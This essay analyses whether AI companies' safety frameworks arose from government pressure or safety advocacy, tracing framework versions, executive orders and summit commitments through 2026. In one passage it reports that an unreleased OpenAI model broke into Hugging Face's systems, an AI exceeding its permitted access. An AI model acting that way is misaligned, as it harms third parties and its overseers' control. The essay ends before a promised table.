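# Regulation or safety advocacy? What the revisions since 2025 show about the origin of AI companies' safety frameworks

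## The safety frameworks and the federal measures withdrawn in January 2025

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for testing its most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and for acting on the results. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

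Observers disagree about why AI companies wrote their safety frameworks. One explanation is that the companies wanted to satisfy governments or act before governments regulated them. Another is that safety researchers inside and near the companies designed the frameworks and pressed for them. Both pressures favored such frameworks in 2023 and 2024, so the frameworks from those years fit either explanation. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and federal pressure eased. What the companies did with their frameworks after that is evidence about why they had them. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what a framework commits a company to and what governments had actually asked for.

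### How a framework works

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, splits the design of these frameworks into two parts. The company defines in advance the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without extra protection. It then commits to adding that protection once a model meets the conditions, and to holding back further training or release if the protection looks insufficient. The conditions are nearly always abilities of the model, known as capability thresholds. Abilities stand in for risk because nobody can directly measure the chance of an engineered pandemic, while a company can measure whether its model helps a novice in the laboratory.

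Anthropic first defines a capability threshold for weapons, then runs evaluations to see how near a model is to it. In version 2.2 of the RSP, the company set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR, staff ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

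If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic has to raise its safeguards to a standard called ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level"). Half of the standard covers security, which means protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could run them without any restrictions. The other half covers misuse by customers. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists measures it was planning in October 2024, including requiring more than one person's authorisation for access to the weights and using software to screen users' requests and the model's answers as they appear. The company backs these requirements with a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

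OpenAI and Google DeepMind use much the same approach under other names. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", which describe the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks of the three companies considered here had both.

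Much depends on how the frameworks' descriptive terms are interpreted. Pistillo reports the complaint that reasonable people could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in the first version of OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI both wrote the phrase and applies it. The companies also control the text and don't need a regulator's agreement to change it. Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. This control weakens the frameworks as safeguards, but it makes their revisions more informative, because a company that wanted to loosen its policy after January 2025 could do so.

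### The published versions

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have issued fifteen labelled versions of their safety frameworks in total. The dates for the first two companies come from Anthropic's changelog and Google DeepMind's version list. OpenAI's dates are printed on its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Company | Version |
|---|---|---|
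| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, beta |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | FSF 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 |
| *20 January 2025* | | *Revocation of Executive Order 14110* |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
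| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | FSF 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published four versions of their safety frameworks before the revocation and eleven after it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered every public version from twelve developers and reached the same totals for these three: nine for Anthropic, four for Google DeepMind and two for OpenAI.

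The list was still current in early December 2026, though OpenAI's entry may soon change. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattack abilities, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not published a third version of the framework by early December.

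The number of versions is a poor measure of change, since RSP 2.2 amended a footnote while RSP 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Version labels also miss some edits. Across the twelve developers, Zhu found nine files whose text a company had changed while keeping the old web address or version number.

### What governments asked for in 2023 and 2024

Of the four relevant government measures from these two years, only Executive Order 14110 had legal force, and it did not call for a framework. The British government and the organisers of the Seoul summit asked for something similar but could not compel anyone to provide it.

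The earliest was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. There were eight promises. Companies would

- test their models for dangerous abilities before release;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
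- protect model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to large social problems.

Several of these later became part of the frameworks, but nothing in the list requires a company to set a danger level in advance or to stop when a model reaches it.

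The promises carried no penalties, and the White House created no mechanism to check on them, though it said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%. Companies may have kept some promises without disclosing it, because most of the promises did not require them to publish evidence. Even so, the pledge evidently left companies a lot of discretion.

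In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It also issued guidance on what such policies should contain, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which came close to describing a framework. In a passage that Pistillo quotes, the government advised companies to define their risk thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. No statute backed the request. Anthropic had published RSP 1.0 six weeks before the summit opened.

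President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Most of the order instructs federal agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes it in the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. Section 4.2, the part that bound AI developers, rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, 2023).

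Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, that is, individual arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the line was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies had to tell the government about

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
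- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, along with any steps taken in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

The red-team clause is the part of the order closest to the subject of the frameworks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on red-team tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" relating to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The RSP covers much of the same material. But the interim duty left companies free to decide whether to test at all. The reports went to the government, and section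 4.2 did not require companies to publish a policy, set a threshold or hold back a model that did badly. A company could therefore have reported alarming results in full and released the model the next day without breaching the section.

NIST's guidelines might have become more demanding, since their stated aim in the order was "promoting consensus industry standards". But they were still guidelines, and a company that expected binding rules to follow was predicting a political outcome.

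Governments first explicitly asked for frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised there to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without mitigation, apply the mitigations, and publish a framework covering these steps. These commitments were also voluntary, and the deadline was the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies joined later, and seventeen Chinese developers made a similar pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, though Google DeepMind had published its framework only four days earlier.

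### The revocation and the order that replaced it

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on AI through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which has little to do with AI. It lists 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda for repeal, and the AI order is the 59th, between one on Covid-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" and never mentions AI. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that Trump did have a reason specific to AI, because he considered the duty to submit safety tests to the government too burdensome and bad for innovation. Order 14148 also told two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the repealed orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate, so agencies' work under the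 AI order was in doubt too.

Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", replaced Biden's order three days later, on 23 January 2025, and directed agencies to remove such barriers. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, credits this second order with revoking the previous administration's AI policies, but Biden's order had already been revoked on 20 January.

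The withdrawal removed very little that companies were legally required to do. The duty to report to the government lapsed, but no federal rule had prevented companies from withdrawing their frameworks just before January's change, and none did just after it. The White House commitments of 2023 stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues point out, and so did the Seoul commitments, whose deadline was three weeks away. Companies' expectations changed more, because a government that had just told its agencies to remove barriers was unlikely to make frameworks compulsory soon.

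## The two explanations of why the frameworks were written

The regulation-driven account is that companies wrote their safety frameworks mainly because of government pressure, and the advocacy-driven account is that they wrote them mainly because of safety researchers. Both accounts have a plausible mechanism and fairly good evidence from 2023 and 2024.

### The regulation-driven account

Economists worked out in the late 1990s how the threat of law can make firms regulate themselves, with pollution in mind. A factory owner who cares nothing for clean rivers may still clean up if that makes an expensive law less likely. Let *L* be the cost of the law to the firm, *p* the chance of the law passing if the firm does nothing, *q* the chance if the firm regulates itself, and *c* the cost of self-regulation. Self-regulation pays when

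*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose a law would cost the firm $100 million, and voluntary standards would cut the chance of it passing from 40% to 10%. The firm should be willing to spend up to $30 million on the standards. The threat of the law has to be credible, because the firm has almost nothing to gain if the law is very unlikely to pass anyway. The voluntary standards also have to be much cheaper than the law.

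Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, gave a reason why voluntary action would lower the chance of a law. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby, which takes time and money. If firms clean up enough beforehand, consumers would gain too little from a law to justify the effort. The economists tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of a law, and found that firms cut releases when membership rose. The measure is indirect, since members may also put pressure on firms in other ways, such as by shopping elsewhere.

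Regulators can also bargain with firms directly. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a companion to their *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), modelled a regulator and a polluter negotiating under the threat of legislation. With a single firm, some agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and the firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. With several firms, each would prefer that the others make the cuts needed to prevent legislation, and the agreement may collapse. Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000) found that some firms in an industry will still have reason to take part while the rest free-ride. This resembles the AI industry in mid-2024, when three developers had detailed frameworks and most had none.

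Political scientists have since tested whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials responded to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict legislation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

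In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when no explicit threat of penalties had prompted the promise. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. They concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters. No regulator inspected AI companies against their frameworks in 2023 or 2024, so if the companies behave like these plants, a framework written to please governments may have changed little inside them. The comparison is loose, though, because every plant already had a binding law to obey.

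In 2023, AI companies had reason to expect regulation. Wang and colleagues point out that when companies signed the White House commitments that July, they said they intended to keep to them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. That autumn, the British government put "Responsible Capability Scaling" on the programme of the Bletchley summit. Holden Karnofsky, one of the main promoters of the frameworks, records this in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In late 2023, a company could reasonably have seen the executive order's reporting duty as the start of stricter regulation.

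The frameworks also required little of companies, at least at first. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the RSP, saw this as a point in the policies' favour. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that the strictest conditions apply only to future, more powerful models, and that companies give up possible future value far more readily than value they already have. A company that wanted to placate regulators would have found the same feature attractive.

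Most of the evidence for the regulation-driven account comes from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Companies that first published a framework after Seoul were keeping a promise that governments had obtained from them, and it had a deadline. The promise was demanding on paper, since in the extreme case signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. But the Seoul commitments cannot explain the first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which came out before the summit. The organisers had, in effect, asked the rest of the industry to do what these three were already doing.

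California came closer than any summit to making frameworks compulsory. Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Google DeepMind published the first FSF while the bill was pending, which fits the regulation-driven account. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's first versions were older than the bill, and Anthropic published RSP 2.0 sixteen days after the veto. The timing of RSP 2.0 counts only slightly against the account, because Anthropic had presumably been working on the revision for months and another bill could always follow.

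The two companies also lobbied differently on the bill. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. A company that only wanted to prevent regulation would be unlikely to have written that letter, but one that hoped to influence the details of the law might have.

### The advocacy-driven account

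The design of the frameworks came from a small group of people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. ARC Evals, as METR was then called, was part of the Alignment Research Center, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had founded. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel introduced Christiano as leading the push to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with ARC Evals on the idea and spent months in 2023 urging companies to adopt it.

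Their central idea, pairing dangerous abilities with required protections, became known as the if-then commitment. In an example from Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, the "if" is a model whose advice could give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person might have $50,000 and six months to spend. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it.

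The conditional form was meant to get people who disagree about AI to sign the same promise. Those who think the danger is close will expect the protections to come into force soon, while those who think it is remote or imaginary will expect to pay for some testing and little else.

ARC Evals set out the general case in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published RSP 1.0. ARC Evals asked companies for the thresholds, protections, tests and conditions for pausing found in the frameworks, and for a way for outsiders to check compliance. It credited Christiano with much of the content and design. It also recommended a provision, later known as a competitor clause, that lets a company relax its safeguards because rivals lack comparable ones. A company could use the clause only after exhausting other remedies, including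 intensive lobbying for regulation, and would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

ARC Evals wrote that safety-concerned companies could take this first step themselves, and that the policies were made for them "rather than designed for policymakers". No other statement from the designers contradicts the regulation-driven account so directly. But it is partly a reply to critics, because ARC Evals edited the paragraph containing it a month after publication, when readers worried that ARC Evals was offering the policies as a substitute for law. Politicians were also discussing the idea from the beginning. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and its footnote to those words cites a California state senator and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, alongside Anthropic.

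Christiano, Hubinger and Karnofsky each explained that autumn what the policies were for. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano estimated that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He thought that still left too much risk for companies to manage alone, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would offer voluntarily. He expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, because they would show what was feasible and make serious precautions seem legitimate. If he had thought they made it less likely, he would have had "significant reservations". He had mostly promoted the policies where the likely alternative was "less rather than more action". This is an answer to the economists' model, because a voluntary policy could not have displaced a law if no law was coming.

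Hubinger described a sequence in which companies would publish policies, governments would see them working and turn them into binding law, and the later, more dangerous stages would require companies to show that they understood what was happening inside their models. He favoured approaching companies before governments because he had seen "a lot more progress" that way. Only Anthropic had published a policy when he wrote, but he had heard encouraging things from other companies and thought they might follow with enough pressure.

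In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately, backed by regulation. He supported conditional policies instead because far more people could agree to them, and because he thought good regulation was so hard to design that somebody should make a first attempt and learn from its faults. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

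The safety-advocacy explanation does not depend on government action. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that the first goal in 2023 had been a "forcing function". Once a company has said publicly that training a certain kind of model would be unsafe without specific protections, its staff will work hard on those protections to avoid the embarrassment of not having them. Anthropic gave the same reason in February 2026 and said it had also hoped that rivals would copy the policy. OpenAI did so three months after the RSP's release in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so after eight. Both recollections come from people defending a rewrite of the RSP, so the posts from 2023 are better evidence of what the designers intended. On most points, they agree with the later accounts.

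The advocacy-driven account explains the content of the frameworks well. It explains less well why the companies agreed to adopt them, since executives hear many proposals from worried researchers and reject most of them. This is a small problem for Anthropic, where some of the advocates worked. The advocates' published writing provides much less evidence about why OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed.

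### The order of events in 2023

Anthropic published the RSP two months after the White House commitments and six weeks before the executive order. Supporters of either account can cite this timing as evidence.

The RSP came before the executive order, but this does not rule out the regulation-driven account, because a firm that hopes to forestall a rule has to act before the rule arrives. In July 2023 the White House had announced both the voluntary commitments and its plan to issue an executive order, so Anthropic knew in September that one was coming. Under that account, Anthropic acted because it expected regulation, and nobody outside the company can date when that expectation began.

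The White House commitments left out the thresholds and pauses at the heart of the RSP, so the RSP's later date does not show that they caused it. Researchers may even have influenced the commitments. ARC Evals was studying whether AI models could acquire resources and copy themselves, and METR pointed out that companies had promised the White House to test for the same thing under the name "self-replication". If the government's list already included researchers' concerns, a company that followed it was also acting on those concerns. The newsletter Transformer later credited the if-then approach to METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government.

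### Frameworks as a model for law

The two explanations overlap most where the advocates discussed law, because the advocates wanted regulation. When a reader of Hubinger's earlier post objected in 2025 that voluntary policies alone would not make companies pause, Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan. In the Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024, Karnofsky gave a rough timetable: voluntary commitments for a year or two, then formal standards and outside audits, then regulation based on whatever had proved practical, perhaps as soon as two years after the primer.

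In the same primer, Karnofsky advised policymakers that it was probably too early to require adherence to specific if-then commitments. Senate Bill 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision that month. A company that hoped to delay regulation would have welcomed the advice, whatever Karnofsky's reasons. But he also wrote that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves, and the bill would have left each company to write its own protocol anyway.

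As early as 2023, one critic replied to Christiano that responsible scaling policies "support regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would end up writing its own rules. On this view, Anthropic had invented a risk framework while ignoring more comprehensive established practice, and lobbying governments to enforce it would create an impression of safety while leaving the company free to keep building larger models.

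Christiano and the critics disagree about whether a voluntary policy lowers the chance of a law (*q* below *p* in the economists' formula) or raises it. The environmental experiments favour the critics, since modest programmes dissuaded even activists and officials. The history of AI law so far gives Christiano some support. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But Karnofsky concedes that much of what these laws and similar bills require is simply to have such a policy, and that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He had hoped that voluntary practice would serve as a "floor" for regulation, but so far regulation seems not to have gone beyond it, which is also what a company trying to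 soften the law would have wanted.

If Christiano was right about the effect, publishing a framework was a mistake for a company that wanted no law at all, but not for one that wanted to shape the law. A company already does most of what a law modelled on its own framework would require, while rivals without a framework would have to catch up. Anthropic says it hoped that policies like the RSP would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". A company following Hubinger's plan could have written that, and so could one seeking a commercial advantage from regulation.

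The balance between the two causes probably varied by company. Advocacy better explains Anthropic's first version, which one of its drafters publicly defended within a month as a step towards binding law. Government pressure better explains the frameworks of companies that first published after Seoul. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to classify because each followed a rival's example while summits and draft laws also gave it reasons to act.

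## What each explanation predicts after January 2025, and how to score the results

Until January 2025, governments and safety researchers pushed AI companies in the same direction. The revocation reduced federal pressure but did not directly affect the researchers, so the two explanations now predict different behaviour. This comparison assumes that whatever made a company write its framework still influences its revisions, which may be false. For example, a company might have written a framework to please ministers, then hired people to run it who now defend it because they believe in it. Its revisions would look driven by advocacy even though the original framework was not. Companies' behaviour after the revocation is therefore better evidence of why they keep their frameworks than of why they first wrote them.

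### Five predictions

In their simplest forms, the two accounts differ on five points.

| What to look at | Regulation-driven account | Advocacy-driven account |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and revision | Companies stop updating their frameworks, or do so less often and less thoroughly | Companies keep revising, at a pace that depends on their models and research |
| Which commitments loosen | Mainly those governments had asked for, such as giving officials access to models or test results | Any, with no special link to what governments had asked for |
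| Companies compared with one another | They loosen at about the same time, because the revocation affected them all | They differ, and companies with stronger safety staff loosen less |
| Places where law tightens | The text changes to match the law and goes little further | The text keeps commitments that no law requires |
| Reasons given | Legal consistency, or the absence of a government demand | Risk, test results and experience with the safeguards |

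Continued publication is easy to check but not very informative, because leaving a document on a website takes almost no effort and companies still had their Seoul promise to keep in January 2025. Revising a framework takes up senior people's time, so continued revision is somewhat better evidence of advocacy.

Which commitments companies loosen should be more revealing. Governments and researchers wanted many of the same things, and by May 2024 the Seoul commitments covered thresholds too, so the useful cases are promises that only one group had pressed for. If a company dropped a promise to show officials its test results but kept an expensive promise to halt training, fading government pressure would be the natural explanation. If it dropped the promise to halt training but kept showing officials its results, that explanation would be less convincing but still possible, because a company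 under less pressure may give up its most expensive promises first.

Comparing companies requires some measure of how strong each one's safety staff are, such as whether they can block a release. The measure has to predate the revisions, because inferring weak staff from a loosened framework assumes the explanation being tested. With only three companies, there are six possible rankings, so a ranking by the strength of safety staff would match a ranking by loosening one time in six by chance.

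Both explanations predict that companies will obey binding laws, so a document that meets a new legal duty isn't evidence of motive. The relevant evidence is whether a company keeps promises that the law doesn't require. A company motivated by regulation has little reason to keep them unless it hopes to influence the next law.

Companies' stated reasons need the most caution. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to testing explanations of single historical cases, advise researchers to treat the evidence as "this source said X" and not as X itself. They imagine a presidential adviser who says that a pension reform passed because the president appealed to the public. The rival explanation is that the chief of staff bribed legislators, and an adviser hiding the bribes might well say the same thing. Similarly, a company that wrote its framework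 to satisfy governments would still describe its revisions in terms of safety. An awkward admission, such as a company writing that it had dropped a safeguard because no law was coming, would be stronger evidence.

### Companies that expect regulation to return

Government pressure can keep influencing companies after it is withdrawn, if they expect it to return. This happened with environmental rules during Trump's first term. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, major carmakers resisted the administration's attempt to eliminate greenhouse gas rules for vehicles, and major oil producers opposed its attempt to eliminate methane rules. PBS's *Politics of climate change put corporations in tough spot* reported that many electric utilities kept investing in wind, solar and gas while the government relaxed pollution rules for old coal plants, because they thought stronger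 rules could return under another president. Resources for the Future's *Why auto companies are bucking Trump administration* judged that a Democratic administration would "surely" bring back the old standards for cars. Alex Flint, who ran a conservative group working on climate policy, told E&E News in *Some industries see Trump's rule killing going too far* that companies were planning beyond a single administration.

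In the earlier example of the economists' formula for self-regulation, voluntary standards were worth up to $30 million to the firm because they cut the chance of a law that would cost it $100 million from 40% to 10%. Suppose a friendlier government takes office, and the chance of a law over the firm's whole planning period falls only to 25%, because a later government may still pass one. If the standards still cut the chance to 10%, they are now worth up to $15 million. The firm would keep standards that cost $5 million but drop standards that cost $20 million. The promises in a safety framework vary widely in cost, so a company that expects regulation to return might keep the framework and cut only the most expensive parts.

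The environmental comparison fits the work behind a framework better than it fits the wording. Power plants run for decades and cars take years to design, so their makers have to guess at future rules. An AI company can restore a deleted paragraph in weeks, but it needs longer to rebuild a security programme or a testing team.

Expectations about regulation can also lead companies in the same industry to act differently. When the Trump administration moved to relax emissions standards, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW, with about 30% of the American market, agreed to stricter ones, while Toyota, General Motors and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration. The four gave regulatory certainty as their reason, according to The Conversation's *Fight or switch*. AI companies that respond differently to the revocation could likewise be expecting different laws in future, regardless of how much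 influence their safety staff have.

### Advocates who wanted a law

The advocacy-driven account also has a complication, because many advocates never expected voluntary frameworks to be enough. In 2023, METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that companies were unlikely to adopt them universally, or to have adequate oversight if they did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that getting companies to pause without regulation had not been a core goal.

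An advocate with these views supports a restrictive promise by one company partly in the hope that it will lead to a law that binds every company. If the law never comes, the promise still slows that company down while its rivals carry on, so the advocate might favour loosening it. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who had written in support of the policies in 2023, argued similarly that their benefits had always depended heavily on their turning into regulation. The commenter thought this was now "extremely unlikely", and said the new version therefore relied on transparency instead.

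Other readers disagreed about whether the loosening was foreseeable. One had thought the if-then structure was the main safety purpose of the policies and doubted that most people would have predicted its removal. Another had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments all along. This matters for scoring because an account should get credit only for what it made likely in advance. The 2023 documents gave moderate reason to expect loosening. METR's competitor clause allowed it, but only as a last resort. Karnofsky denied that a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted the 2026 rewrite and gave design flaws as the main reason, so his explanation doesn't quite match this version of the account either.

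A safety advocate that loosens its framework because no law has come should still be asking for the law, and should keep the parts of the framework that would help legislators write it, such as published risk assessments. A company that was relieved to escape regulation would have no reason to do either, but one hoping to shape the law might do both.

### Observations that fit both accounts

With these complications, each account can explain both a framework that stays the same and one that loosens. A framework could stay the same because safety staff are determined to keep it or because the company is waiting for regulation to return. Loosening could follow from the absence of government pressure, or from advocates giving up on a law.

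Suppose, for illustration, that a company that responds only to current government pressure has an 80% chance of loosening its framework after the revocation, and a company that expects regulation to return has a 20% chance. If these two versions of the regulation-driven account are equally plausible, the account as a whole gives loosening a 50% chance. Suppose also that committed advocates would loosen the framework 20% of the time, and advocates who had been counting on a law would do so 70% of the time. If these two versions are equally plausible too, the advocacy-driven account gives loosening a 45% chance. Knowing whether a company loosened its framework would then barely help an observer decide between the two accounts.

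Several other observations are nearly as unhelpful. Differences between companies fit both accounts, because of the carmakers' example. So do safety reasons for a revision and obedience to a new law. The more useful observations are narrower:

- a company loosens promises that only governments wanted and keeps costlier ones;
- a company cuts its voluntary framework down to what a new law requires;
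- a company strengthens a safeguard that no government has asked for, at real cost to itself.

The first two favour the regulation-driven account and the last favours advocacy. None of them is conclusive, because companies may also change their frameworks for reasons that have little to do with either.

### Explanations that need neither account

Competition is the most obvious of these reasons. A company that delays a model while rivals release theirs loses customers, and it may loosen its framework even if government pressure and its own staff haven't changed. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic's main justification for its February 2026 rewrite was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The problem is older than AI. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, describes critics'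 view that members of voluntary schemes behave opportunistically when nobody punishes them for breaking the rules.

Companies may also learn from applying their rules. A threshold that seemed clear on paper may turn out to be impossible to measure, or a safeguard may take effort that would do more good elsewhere. GovAI reports that Anthropic also argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Both a company that cared only about safety and one that found the safeguards expensive would want to fix that, so this explanation is hard to check from the outside.

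Finally, models become more capable, and sometimes they cause harm. As a model approaches a threshold, its developer has to replace general promises with detailed ones, and may also discover how burdensome the promises are to keep. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that an incident can have a similar effect.

Each explanation predicts different revisions. If competition is the cause, changes should follow rivals' releases and take the form of competitor clauses. If companies are learning from practice, they should revise rules they have already used, tightening some and loosening others. If a new model or an accident prompts a change, the change should concern the abilities involved. The causes can also combine. For example, competition may put pressure on a company to loosen its framework, while the strength of its safety staff determines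 whether it does.

Leaving out a rival explanation can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, when a company loosens an expensive safeguard in 2025, regulation looks like the origin of its framework if the only alternative is that its safety staff got their way. But if competition could have led the company to loosen the safeguard under either explanation, the change may be about equally likely under both.

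### Weighing one observation

The standard way to score an observation is to ask how likely it would be if each account were true. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule then updates the odds between the accounts:

*new odds* = *old odds* × *P*(observation | advocacy) / *P*(observation | regulation)

Here *P*(observation | advocacy) is the probability of the observation if the advocacy-driven account is true. Suppose that in mid-2025 a company strengthens a safeguard no government had asked for, and that this has an illustrative probability of 0.6 under the advocacy-driven account and 0.3 under the regulation-driven account. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who began with even odds should raise their confidence in the advocacy-driven account from 50% to 67%.

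The result depends heavily on the inputs. In the next table, the probability under the advocacy-driven account stays at 0.6 while the other two numbers vary. Each cell shows the final confidence in the advocacy-driven account.

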